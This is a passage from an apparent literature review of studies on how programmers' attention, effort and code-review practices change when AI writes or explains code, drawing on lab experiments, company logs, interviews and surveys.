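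Looking time is a somewhat better guide. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues in which the time people spent looking at buggy code correlated with the number of bugs they found. The causation could run the other way, since people who have just found a bug will keep looking at it. Scoring the planted faults would have shown whether the extra 15 seconds helped people find them.

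### The prompt as a review aid

Khojah and colleagues included the prompt mainly to make the label realistic, but 14 of the 32 participants used it in their reviews. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. Seven treated it as documentation, and two did both.

People who used the prompt as a requirement looked back and forth between it and the code. One labelled function had a prompt for a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin, but the comment inside the function described a conversion to Fahrenheit. A reviewer could notice the mismatch by comparing the two, or from the function's name. One participant who found a discrepancy asked whether the change's author had intended the code to work that way.

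People who used the prompt as documentation usually read it before looking at the code. This saves time, but it also leads them to expect the code to do certain things, and they may then assume that it does, as the beginners studied by Zi and colleagues did.

A prompt is most useful to a reviewer who didn't write it, but it still can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. The payment function matches its prompt exactly, so comparing the two could even reassure the reviewer.

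Most agents now work from a long exchange instead of a single prompt. Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping the whole exchange with the code, outside the source files, so that reviewers can consult it. That would help reviewers answer specific questions, such as why a time limit is 30 seconds, but reading the whole exchange for every change would add a lot of time to reviewing, which is already slow.

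### Slower reactions with an assistant

White and colleagues asked 20 students to read six pieces of Java code that the researchers had prepared, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For three of the pieces, students could ask Google's Gemini model to explain the code in a browser on a second screen. After each piece, they took a four-question quiz without Gemini. Gemini explained the code but had not written it, so the results apply most directly to a reviewer who asks an assistant what a diff does.

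Students wore the vibrating motor while reading and during the quiz. Across both stages, they reacted 11.2% more slowly on the tasks with Gemini. The difference was 12.7% during reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available. These figures exclude responses made while students were typing their questions, so typing doesn't explain the difference. Including those responses would have raised the overall figure to 13.5%.

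White and colleagues argue that Gemini gave students a second task. Besides understanding the code, they had to write questions, read the answers and decide whether to believe them. In line with this, Gemini slowed reactions by similar amounts on the shortest and longest pieces of code, 8.9% and 9.5%. The difference was 15.2% on medium-length pieces, but that was because students without Gemini reacted unusually fast there.

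The slower reactions in the quiz are harder to explain. White and colleagues suggest that students who had used Gemini had a weaker mental model of the code and had to work harder to answer. About a quarter of participants described letting the AI's explanations replace reading the code. Because the code stayed on screen during the quiz, some of them may have been reading it properly for the first time. But the extra work of using Gemini could also have tired the students who used it, however well they understood the code.

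The quiz scores don't help choose between these explanations. Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without it. They got every question right on about half of the tasks, which left little room for an assistant to raise their scores. Such an easy quiz could also have missed a modest loss of understanding.

### Less effort when the model writes

The largest study to combine these instruments found signs of lower effort with AI. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded 60 computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen. Each student had 20 minutes for each of two small Java programs, such as a shopping cart, and could use ChatGPT for one. The researchers gave most instructions as diagrams so that students couldn't simply paste them into the chat.

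Of the ten bodily signals the researchers analysed, only the theta/alpha ratio differed over the whole experiment. It was lower with ChatGPT, which suggests a lower mental load. Three measures of skin conductance and two of heart-rate variability showed no difference, but these were available only for the 34 students in Bari. Graduate students responded to the AI in much the same way as undergraduates.

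The pattern was less consistent when the researchers analysed the two tasks separately. Students with ChatGPT had a lower theta/alpha ratio only during the first task and blinked more only during the second. People tend to blink less when they read demanding material on a screen, and Burelli and colleagues interpret both the lower ratio and the increased blinking as signs of reduced engagement.

The evidence would be stronger if both signals had changed in both tasks. With ten signals and several analyses, some findings could be due to chance, and the researchers corrected for multiple tests only within each group of signals, not across all of them. The blinking result could also have a more ordinary explanation, since students had less to read while they waited for ChatGPT to reply.

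The effect, if it is real, is small. In the main analysis, AI use and task order together explained about 2% of the variation in the theta/alpha ratio. Differences between people explained much more, so a manager could not tell from a programmer's EEG whether the programmer was using ChatGPT.

Early in the task, students working without AI were more likely to write good code if their background skin conductance was higher. This relationship disappeared when students used ChatGPT, possibly because the quality of unaided work depends heavily on how engaged the student is, while the quality of work with AI also depends on what the model returns. If so, a wristband that helps predict when a programmer is doing well might no longer do so once a model writes the code.

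Burelli and colleagues conclude that programming with AI is cognitively distinct from programming alone, not just faster. Their comparison supports this for writing code by hand versus getting it from a model, but it doesn't show that checking a model's code differs from checking a colleague's.

### Checking and fatigue

*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the work of checking AI-written code. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, 60 participants did three Python tasks in an experiment comparing inline suggestions, a chat window, structured prompting and no AI. All the AI versions used the same model, so differences between them came from the interface. AI lowered workload, shortened the tasks and improved correctness, but stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next.

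The researchers connect that rise to an index they call verification load. It combines failures, the time before the code first compiles, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. The index partly mediates the rise in stress and fatigue, meaning that the rise gets smaller once the analysis takes the index into account. Suppose fatigue goes up by ten points over a session, but by only six after this adjustment. The index would then account for four of the ten points. (These numbers are invented.)

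This doesn't prove that checking makes people tired. A tired programmer pauses more, makes more failed attempts and rewrites more code, so fatigue could raise the index. Difficult code would also raise both fatigue and the index. The experimenters controlled which interface people used, but not how much checking they had to do. To show that checking causes fatigue, an experiment would have to vary the amount of checking, for example by giving some people code that had already passed an independent review.

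### Comparing the results

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bertram and colleagues | Patches presented as automated or as human work | Gaze shifted from code to tests for automated patches |
| Tang and colleagues | Knowing or not knowing that Copilot wrote the code | More searching and higher rated workload for those who knew |
| Khojah and colleagues | Human-written code with or without an AI label | Longer looking time with the label, same scan length |
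| White and colleagues | Reading code with or without an AI to explain it | Slower reactions with AI, no detectable change in rated workload |
| Burelli and colleagues | Writing code with or without ChatGPT | Some signs of lower load with ChatGPT, most signals unchanged |
| Fan and colleagues | Programming with AI or without it | Lower workload with AI, but stress and fatigue rose across tasks |

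The slower reactions in the Java experiment suggest more effort and the lower theta/alpha ratio in Bari and Copenhagen suggests less, but the two experiments used AI differently. Students with Gemini had to read its explanations as well as the code, while students with ChatGPT could avoid much of the writing. Effort may well go down when a model takes over part of a task and up when it adds something to read. A coding agent does both, so a programmer's total effort could fall even if reviewing gets harder.

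Nothing in the table shows that reviewing AI-written code takes more effort than reviewing equally good human-written code. The closest evidence is the false-label experiment, which shows that a label can make people look at the same code for longer. That experiment used only human-written code, so it can't show whether real AI-written code is also harder to check, for instance because its mistakes are less obvious.

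### Felt effort and measured effort

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, by White and colleagues, has better evidence that participants worked harder with Gemini than that the work felt easier. Participants rated their workload about the same with and without Gemini, and a second questionnaire, about the difficulty of the task, also showed no significant difference.

White and colleagues conclude that people don't notice the effort they spend on managing an AI tool. That is plausible, but the analysis could detect a much smaller change in reaction times than in workload ratings, because it used 8,048 reaction times and only about 120 ratings, six from each person. Students also filled in NASA-TLX after the quiz, so their ratings covered a stage in which nobody had Gemini.

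Reaction times and workload ratings also measure different things. Someone who listens to a radio play while washing up will probably react more slowly to a tap on the shoulder than someone who washes up in silence, because they have less attention to spare. But they won't necessarily say the washing-up was harder. Reviewers could likewise be right that a task felt no harder and still have less attention left for a suspicious line of code.

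Workload ratings do sometimes change along with other evidence. Participants whom Tang and colleagues told about Copilot rated their workload higher and searched the code more. Burelli and colleagues tested whether each of the six NASA-TLX scales related differently to performance with and without AI. Only physical demand did, which is surprising because programming takes little physical effort.

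The mismatch in the false-label experiment depends on what participants meant by being thorough. The extra looking time is some evidence that they took more care over the code, but their saccades don't support a claim of closer reading. Twenty of the 32 participants said they used the same approach and criteria for labelled and unlabelled code. Some of them still gave labelled passages a quick extra look, but didn't describe this as a deliberate strategy.

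People's impressions of their own effort are incomplete, but these studies don't show that those impressions are badly wrong. The silent-defect experiments, in which people were confident about code that didn't work, provide stronger evidence of misjudgement.

### Attention over a working day

None of these studies measured attention over hours of continuous review. Khojah and colleagues studied each person for an hour, including an interview. Burelli and colleagues' sessions lasted about 90 minutes, with at most 40 minutes of programming. Fan and colleagues relied mainly on a single session, with a small check the next day.

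The order in which people reviewed the four files within the hour had no detectable effect on how long they looked at the code. This gives no sign of a vigilance decrement, but looking time is a poor test for one because a tired reviewer can look at a line for as long as an alert reviewer and take in less.

Burelli and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues in which professional developers wore a wristband during a working day. The developers' ratings of their cognitive load rose with skin conductance and skin temperature. The study shows that day-long recording is practical, but a rating of load doesn't show whether someone would have noticed a defect.

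A wristband may also be too crude for this purpose, since skin conductance and heart-rate variability didn't even distinguish students who were using ChatGPT from those who weren't. The vibrating motor looks more promising because it is cheap, it detected a difference among only 20 people, and reviewers type less than authors do, so the button would get in their way less often. It would still measure only a reviewer's spare attention, so researchers would also have to plant defects at different times of day and count how many the reviewer caught.

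## Field studies and tool logs on how programmers' attention is divided

A laboratory session of an hour or two reveals little about how people concentrate over a working week, when they also have to answer messages and wait for agents. Studies of real work cover months or years. They show that programmers who use AI return to their editor from other windows more often, and that some do unrelated work while an agent runs. They rarely show whether anyone concentrated worse as a result, because most logs record only what people did. The best-documented change is an increase in reviewing. At one company that opened its records to researchers, each reviewer now handles about twice as many changes as before.

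### Flow

*EditFlow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines flow as full immersion in a task, with energised focus, involvement and enjoyment. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who named flow, associated it with clear goals, immediate feedback and a challenge that matches the person's skill.

Writing code often meets these conditions. Someone writing the payment function in the earlier example knows what the next line has to do, and an error message appears within seconds if the line doesn't work. Reviewing the function is less suited to flow, because reviewers are looking for problems that may not be there and rarely hear about the ones they missed. The same is true of reviewing a colleague's code, so programmers could lose flow simply because they review more, whether or not AI wrote the code.

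Flow is also different from careful checking. A programmer can be absorbed in accepting one suggestion after another and still miss a silent defect. Losing flow makes work less enjoyable and probably slower, but it doesn't prove that more defects get through.

### What an interruption costs

The hardest part of an interruption is often getting back to work afterwards, because the programmer's mental model of the code has faded. A reviewer who answers a message just after realising that a timeout leaves the outcome of a payment unknown may come back to a tidy retry loop and forget what was bothering them. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that developers spend significant time rebuilding context after interruptions, and that they make more errors and feel more frustrated.

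In 2005, Gloria Mark and her colleagues reported that information workers took about 25 minutes on average to return to an interrupted task. They usually did other work in between, so this mostly measures how long they were away from the task rather than how long they took to recover. Popular articles often say it takes 23 minutes to recover from an interruption, a figure that goes back to Mark's research on office work.

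Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber studied 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers, who began editing within a minute in only about a tenth of the sessions. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) give longer times of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work, which they credit to a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues. None of these figures applies to every interruption. The time before a programmer's first edit includes reading they might have needed to do anyway, and a reviewer may never make an edit.

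Programmers also interrupt themselves. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a 2018 study of 4,910 tasks by 17 developers, in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. This may be because people often leave a task when they get stuck, in which case the task's difficulty would explain both the switch and the slow return. Waiting for an agent falls between self-interruption and external interruption, since the tool causes the pause but the programmer decides what to do during it.

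### Completions

A programmer using a completion tool stays in the same file, with the same goal, but has to judge a suggestion every few seconds. Each judgement is too brief to make anyone forget what they were doing, but there are so many that they become a problem. In a deployment that Bui and Evangelopoulos describe, developers initially accepted 4.9% of suggestions, so they saw about 19 unwanted suggestions for each one they used. A tool that delayed its suggestions raised acceptance to 18.6%. People can ignore many suggestions almost without reading them, so the number of suggestions overstates the number of interruptions.

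Liu and colleagues tested Cursor and Claude Code on 50 real sets of edits and concluded that 68.81% of the suggestions disrupted programmers' flow, by which they meant a natural order of edits. For instance, after adding a parameter to a function call, a programmer would naturally update the function's definition next, so a suggestion to edit a distant file instead would break the flow.

This is a sensible way to judge suggestions, but the 68.81% figure doesn't measure programmers' state of mind. Only 8.83% of suggestions were correct edits that came at the wrong time, so most of the others were apparently bad suggestions. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes effort, but it may not interrupt a programmer's train of thought.

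### Assistants that interrupt

Pu and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant starts the exchange. Eighteen participants each did three programming tasks with three versions of an assistant. The first mostly responded to requests. The second also sent messages and edited code unprompted. The third did the same, but also showed a cursor where it was working and attached conversations to particular lines.

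On a seven-point scale, participants rated disruption at 1.56 with the basic version, 4.61 with the unprompted one and 3.78 with the version that showed its cursor. According to the paper, the cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the difference between the last two ratings could easily be chance (p = 0.131). Participants took about 17 minutes per task on average, with no significant difference between versions, but 18 participants were too few to show whether the interruptions caused a modest delay.

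Participants spent about 19 seconds interpreting each action by the unprompted assistants, compared with 34.5 seconds for the basic version. Pu and colleagues suggest that well-timed help is easier to understand. The unprompted messages may also have contained less to understand, since many only acknowledged that the participant had finished a block of code and offered further help.

Timing had a clearer effect. Disruptions happened in about 5% of interactions while participants were writing code but in only 1.5% while they were debugging, when they often wanted help. The researchers designed the assistant to treat a pause in typing as a sign of spare attention, but participants said they were often thinking hard during long pauses. This rule would be especially bad for reviewers, who can think for minutes without typing.

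A better rule would be to interrupt only when the expected benefit outweighs the harm of breaking the person's concentration. Bui and Evangelopoulos looked at public information about five widely used coding agents and found no clear evidence that any of them calculates this harm or deliberately stays silent.

### Waiting for an agent

When a programmer gives a task to an agent, there may be nothing to review for several minutes. The programmer can watch the agent, read the surrounding code, answer messages or start something else. Reading the surrounding code would prepare them for the review, but if they answered messages or started something else, they would have to rebuild their mental model when the diff arrives.

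The research organisation METR recorded an early version of this pattern in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output or doing nothing. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster, possibly because waiting feels easier than writing code.

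The trial used tools from February to June 2025, so the slowdown is no longer a good estimate of AI's effect on programming speed. In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among ten developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new participants, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

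Both results are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The data therefore probably miss some of the biggest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but can't say how much. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate respondents gave of their own speed-up was threefold, a figure METR has reasons to doubt.

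In the follow-up, some developers had trouble reporting how long a task took because they often did unrelated work while the agent was running. If a developer spends 25 minutes on something else during the hour between the request and the finished change, it isn't obvious whether the task took 60 minutes or 35. Neither figure accounts for any time the developer lost getting back into the task.

Whether it pays to do other work during a wait depends on these costs:

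time gained = length of the wait − time to get into the other task − time to get back

A programmer who switches to other work and back during a six-minute wait gains two minutes if each switch takes two minutes, but loses two if each takes four. Longer waits leave more time for other work, but also more time to forget what they asked for. The formula doesn't account for the most worrying possibility, that programmers may save time by starting the review before their mental model has recovered.

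*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source agent. According to the summary in *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), more automation can reduce the user's effort but raises concerns about transparency. That paper also cites a study in which developers who worked with an agent step by step often did better than those who handed over the whole task. Staying involved takes more attention, but afterwards the programmer doesn't have to work out everything the agent did.

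### Several agents at once

A programmer can fill the wait by starting another agent. Suppose each agent works alone for a minutes, and the programmer then needs s minutes to check the result and write the next request. The number of agents that one person can keep busy is

1 + a / s

If agents work for 20 minutes and each check takes five, one programmer can keep five agents busy. But if the agents are changing the payment code, a database and a web page, each diff requires a different mental model. If rebuilding the right model takes another five minutes, each check takes ten and the limit falls to three agents.

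A programmer who runs five agents anyway has to let finished work pile up or spend less time on each check. The programmer may be tempted to skip rebuilding an understanding of the code, because a diff looks readable without it. The flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that dividing attention like this is risky, but there appears to be no published experiment that measures how many more defects programmers miss when they review the same agent changes in parallel rather than one at a time.

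### What the logs count

In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors from October 2022 to October 2024. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month since April 2024, and the other half had never used it. The researchers counted how often people returned to the editor from another window each month. The monthly count rose by about 6.4 each month among AI users and fell by about 7.6 among the others. Over two years, these trends would shift the difference between the groups by roughly 320 returns a month, or about 15 per working day.

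The AI users may have been programming more. The number of characters they typed grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users, so returns per hour of programming would have been a fairer measure. A return can also follow either a two-second look at documentation for the same task or half an hour on something else. Sergeyuk and colleagues describe AI-assisted work as more fragmented and cognitively demanding. The logs give some support for fragmentation but don't measure mental demand.

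In a separate survey of 62 professionals, 25.8% said that AI had increased their switching between tasks or lines of thought, 21% said AI had reduced it, and 53.2% saw no change. A software architect said that AI saved a few seconds whenever they would otherwise have searched Google. An assistant inside the editor can reduce switching by answering a question without sending the programmer to a browser. ChatGPT in a browser doesn't have this advantage, although one conversation may replace visits to several pages.

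In *Programming by Chat*, Tang and colleagues examined 11,579 chat sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which 899 developers had saved in public projects between September 2024 and March 2026. The median session had three messages from the developer. Requests to adjust existing code made up 24.8% of messages, compared with 5.9% for requests to build something new. So most of these developers weren't writing a complete specification and leaving the tool to carry it out unattended.

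Developers often opened a new chat to continue the same task, so short sessions don't mean short attention spans. Some also had the AI write planning and progress files to carry work from one session to the next, which should make resuming easier. Only 4% of messages asked the AI to check code or its results, but this figure doesn't measure how much developers checked themselves, because they can read a diff without sending a message. Two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor, and the researchers excluded command-line tools such as Claude Code, so the data provide little evidence about people supervising several agents at work.

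Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked about concentration directly. They surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Participants rated how AI affected three aspects of their work, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better):

| | October 2024 | April 2025 | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
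| Speed and usefulness of feedback | 3.73 | 3.95 | 0.038 |
| Mental effort | 3.74 | 3.60 | 0.195 |
| Flow | 3.54 | 3.36 | 0.195 |

Only the improvement in feedback was statistically significant. The average rating for flow stayed above 3, so participants still thought on balance that AI helped them concentrate, although Vella and Blincoe write of "eroding developer experience". But the number who said AI made their flow worse rose from 7 to 19 out of 94, calculated from the paper's percentages. One of them reported spending less time "in the zone" because they switched to other things while the AI produced code.

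The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what caused these changes. Most participants changed which tools they used between the two surveys, and the average number of AI tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. Using more tools might have disrupted flow even if each tool worked well. Participants also reported a shift from creating code towards checking it, which could make flow harder to reach even without more interruptions.

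| Evidence | Does it show more switching? | Does it show lost concentration? |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeyuk and colleagues: more returns to the editor among AI users | Yes, but they also programmed more | No |
| METR: unrelated work while agents run | Yes, by developers' own accounts | No |
| Tang and colleagues: short chat sessions | No, several can belong to one task | No |
| Vella and Blincoe: more people reporting worse flow | In some individual accounts | Some, but only self-reported, and the average fall could be chance |
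| Pu and colleagues: unprompted help | Yes | Yes, for moments during a short task |

### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured as merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

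The company's output in April 2026 was close to double its original level. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. Because developers started at different times, He and colleagues could compare each developer's change with that of coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. But developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

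Each reviewer received about twice as many pull requests, and the additional ones were larger, so the amount of code to review probably more than doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were. When people reviewed a change, they increasingly approved it without a comment. They may have been paying less attention, or an automated reviewer may have already raised the obvious points.

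The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) stayed flat, as did later fixes. This looks like good evidence that review quality held up. However, a revert depends on more than the quality of the review. The change has to be defective, the defect has to get past review, and someone has to notice it and decide to undo the change. The revert rate could stay flat even while reviewing got worse, as these invented numbers show:

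| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective changes | 100 (10%) | 160 (8%) |
| Caught in review | 60 (60%) | 80 (50%) |
| Missed in review | 40 | 80 |
| Later noticed and reverted | 20 | 40 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |

Here the code improves just enough to cancel out the weaker reviewing, and twice as many defects get through. Automated reviewers could also compensate for people who pay less attention. Counting reverts also misses defects that nobody has noticed yet, and the biggest increase in output came late in the study, which left less time for such defects to surface.

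The flat revert rate is evidence against a collapse in the checking process as a whole. If the code had stayed equally defective and review had caught 30% of defects instead of 60%, the revert rate in this example would have risen from 2% to 3.5%. A change that large should have been visible among so many pull requests. But the result is weak evidence about human reviewers, who may never have prevented many reverts, since few of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified concerned defects.

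*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed projects from 224 organisations working on AI and found that human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines. The rate fell for changes with and without traces of AI, and the two rates converged. Changes with traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted the weight of different contributors. Whether a change gets reviewed may therefore depend more on who submitted it than on whether AI helped to write it.

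These results could be consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer and drew more comments after firms adopted agents, if changes have also grown. For example, if the average change grew from 200 to 500 lines and the average number of comments rose from four to five, comments per thousand lines would fall from 20 to 10.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. A lack of other reviewers may explain some of this, but not all of it, because when people worked with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for changes people made without AI.

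## Surveys, interviews and programmers' own accounts

Company records show reviewers approving more changes without comment, but they don't show why or what the work feels like. In interviews, experienced developers describe taking deliberate shortcuts. Programmers disagree sharply about whether working with AI is draining or enjoyable, and many of those who enjoy it hardly read the code.

### The shortcuts developers describe

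*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on 17 interviews with developers, held in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. Twelve worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers and sells GitHub Copilot. Mitchell and colleagues relied on these interviews for their claim that developers take shortcuts. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent evidence.

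The developers did a lot of their checking before the agent wrote anything. They listed files it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small, so developers who leave an agent alone for an hour may behave differently.

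After the agent finished, the developers used four shortcuts to review its code. The last column of the table below shows each shortcut applied to the payment function from the first section, which can charge a customer twice.

| Shortcut | What a developer using it does | What it would show about the payment function |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the plan | Reads the plan and the end result, and skips the steps between | The plan was to retry failed payments, and the code does that |
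| Judge the test results | Reads the results in place of the code | The test passes |
| Skim | Glances at function names, inputs and the agent's summary | The names are accurate and the inputs look normal |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | Accepts its use of a library they don't know | Nothing, unless they know how the payment service treats repeats |

A reviewer could use all four shortcuts and still approve the double charge. Each one tests whether the code matches what somebody already had in mind, and nobody had thought about lost replies.

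The second shortcut Dhanorkar and colleagues describe is treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Several developers were more careful, saying that how far they could rely on passing tests depended on the quality of the tests. One thought that programmers could stop looking at the source code altogether, but only if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the product's designers wanted. That condition is very hard to meet, as the payment example shows.

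Reading every line isn't enough either. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the answers are right, but two models that learned from similar code can easily make the same mistake.

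Some developers insisted on reading and understanding every line of serious work. One explained that colleagues make decisions in meetings assuming that the developer knows exactly how the code behaves. This is a reason to understand code even when it has no defects and passes its tests.

The interviews also suggest why thorough reviewing is so tiring. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a long time trying to understand the code, because an agent had written it. Developers also felt they had to review the whole change again after each correction, because the agent might have altered something else.

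While analysing the interviews, the researchers disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or just a way of coping. They settled this by looking at the developers' motives, and concluded that the shortcuts were necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to check. But a developer's motive for skipping the code doesn't affect how many defects get through, so an understandable response to overload can still be a bad way to review payment code. The study didn't compare these accounts with the developers' actual reviews, so it can't show how many defects they missed by taking shortcuts.

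### Complaints about AI slop

"AI slop" is a popular term for low-quality material made with AI, usually in large amounts. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 of programmers' posts about it on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News.

Many of the complaints are about workload. One poster's team of six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day, or five each. Another poster felt like the first person to look at the code. Reviewers also resented finding errors in a colleague's code and then seeing the colleague paste their comments into the model as its next prompt. In these cases the reviewer is doing the job of the person who requested the code, and that person contributes little and slows the process down.

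Some programmers missed the pleasure of the work. One, who liked writing code but not cleaning it up, asked what good it did to save an hour or two of writing if they then had to spend the same time on cleanup. Another said that even a colleague's badly written code could contain "pieces of brilliance" that showed a deep understanding of the problem, whereas in AI slop "there is nothing".

That last complaint points to a difference between AI-written code and a colleague's code that error counts would miss. Even if the two were equally hard to check, a reviewer might learn less from the AI-written code or care less about it. Reviewers also get to know how a colleague thinks by reading their code, which may be part of what makes reviewing bearable.

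The posts can't show how common these feelings are. The researchers searched for the exact phrase "ai slop" in September 2025, and people who are happy with AI-written code seldom call it slop. They also dropped one discussion because it was about using AI successfully and didn't treat slop as a problem. These choices suited a study of how programmers talk about slop, but Baltes and colleagues warn against generalising from how often each topic came up.

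The researchers used Claude Code to label the posts by topic. One of them then checked every label and changed 234.

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) argues that reviewers' time is a shared resource. Each contributor gains by producing more code, while the work of checking it falls on everyone else. The paper's example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026, the project ended its rewards for reporting security flaws because plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports had taken up too much of the reviewers' time.

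The closure is better evidence of a burden than angry posts are, because the project gave up something useful to escape it. However, the project was dealing with bug reports from strangers rather than code. Programmers reviewing their own agent's work face a different problem, because they can stop the agent whenever they like and have no colleague to blame for what it produces.

### Enjoying code without reading it

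Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues (2025), in *Good Vibrations?*, studied people who like vibe coding. They analysed 46 Reddit discussions and 88 LinkedIn posts about it, interviewed 11 people who had tried it, and concluded that flow and joy were central to the experience.

One interviewee with 46 years of programming experience had given up in frustration because updating one library kept breaking another, and said that working with AI "brings back the joy of programming". Another described handing decisions to the agent as "sort of intoxicating", because programmers normally have to decide so much for themselves.

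Vibe coders don't spend most of their time reviewing, which isn't well suited to flow. They ask for a change, run the program and see whether it does what they wanted, so they have a clear goal and get quick feedback from using the program. Pimenova and colleagues list "little to no code reading and writing" among the defining features of vibe coding.

Having to read AI-written code can spoil the enjoyment of programming with AI. One Reddit commenter felt more mentally exhausted at the end of the day from working very fast and being "in constant code review mode". Some vibe coders ask a model to review the code instead, which keeps the work enjoyable. Pimenova and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well this works compared with ordinary review.

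The study is therefore good evidence that some people love making software with AI, but weak evidence that anyone loves reviewing the code it writes. It has the opposite selection problem to the slop study, because people who join vibe coding forums or volunteer for interviews about vibe coding are likely to be keener on it than most. The choice of website also affected the results, with more positive posts on LinkedIn, where people use their real names and employers may be reading, than on Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms.

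Pimenova and colleagues also didn't measure flow. They hadn't planned to study it, but used the theory of flow to interpret what people had written. A poster who praises the "flow" of working with an agent may mean deep absorption, or only that they enjoyed the session.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys can reach programmers who never post about AI, but the figures depend heavily on who answered and how the question was worded. Harness (2026) surveyed engineers and managers about AI and productivity. The companies Stack Overflow and JetBrains survey developers every year. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) and IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) describe their latest results. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) has surveyed workers about mental fatigue from AI tools.

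| Survey | Who answered | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 700 engineers and managers at large companies in five countries | Software delivery tools, including ways to see what AI-written code costs |
| Stack Overflow's annual survey | 30,903 volunteers in 169 countries, recruited through its own site, blog and mailing list | Services for sharing technical knowledge |
| JetBrains | 28,945 developers worldwide | Code editors and an AI assistant |
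| BCG | 1,488 workers, not only programmers | Advice to companies, including on adopting AI |

The best-known result comes from Harness, which reported that 81% of respondents "say developers spend more time in code review since adopting AI coding tools". Computer Weekly reported that 81% were themselves spending more time reviewing AI-generated code, which is a different claim. The respondents included managers, who may have been estimating how their staff spend their time, and the original wording covers all code review, not only review of AI-generated code.

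Harness didn't state in its release how many of the 81% were managers. Managers and engineers answered another question quite differently. 15% of managers had no concerns about AI productivity data being used to evaluate them, compared with 4% of engineers.

Harness also reports an estimate that developers spend about 31% of their time on "invisible work", such as reviewing AI-written code, fixing bugs and switching between tools. Harness says nobody tracks this work, so the figure is a guess, and it comes from a company that offers to make such work visible. The claim that review time has increased is much easier to believe because it matches the records of firms that adopted agents, though only 28% of respondents put the increase above 30%.

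Stack Overflow published its latest survey on 6 October 2026. Of the 17,464 people who answered its question about AI use, 65.9% used coding assistants or agents. Almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. This is sensible, but it depends on people knowing when something is easy to verify. The payment function looks easy to verify because it is short and comes with a test.

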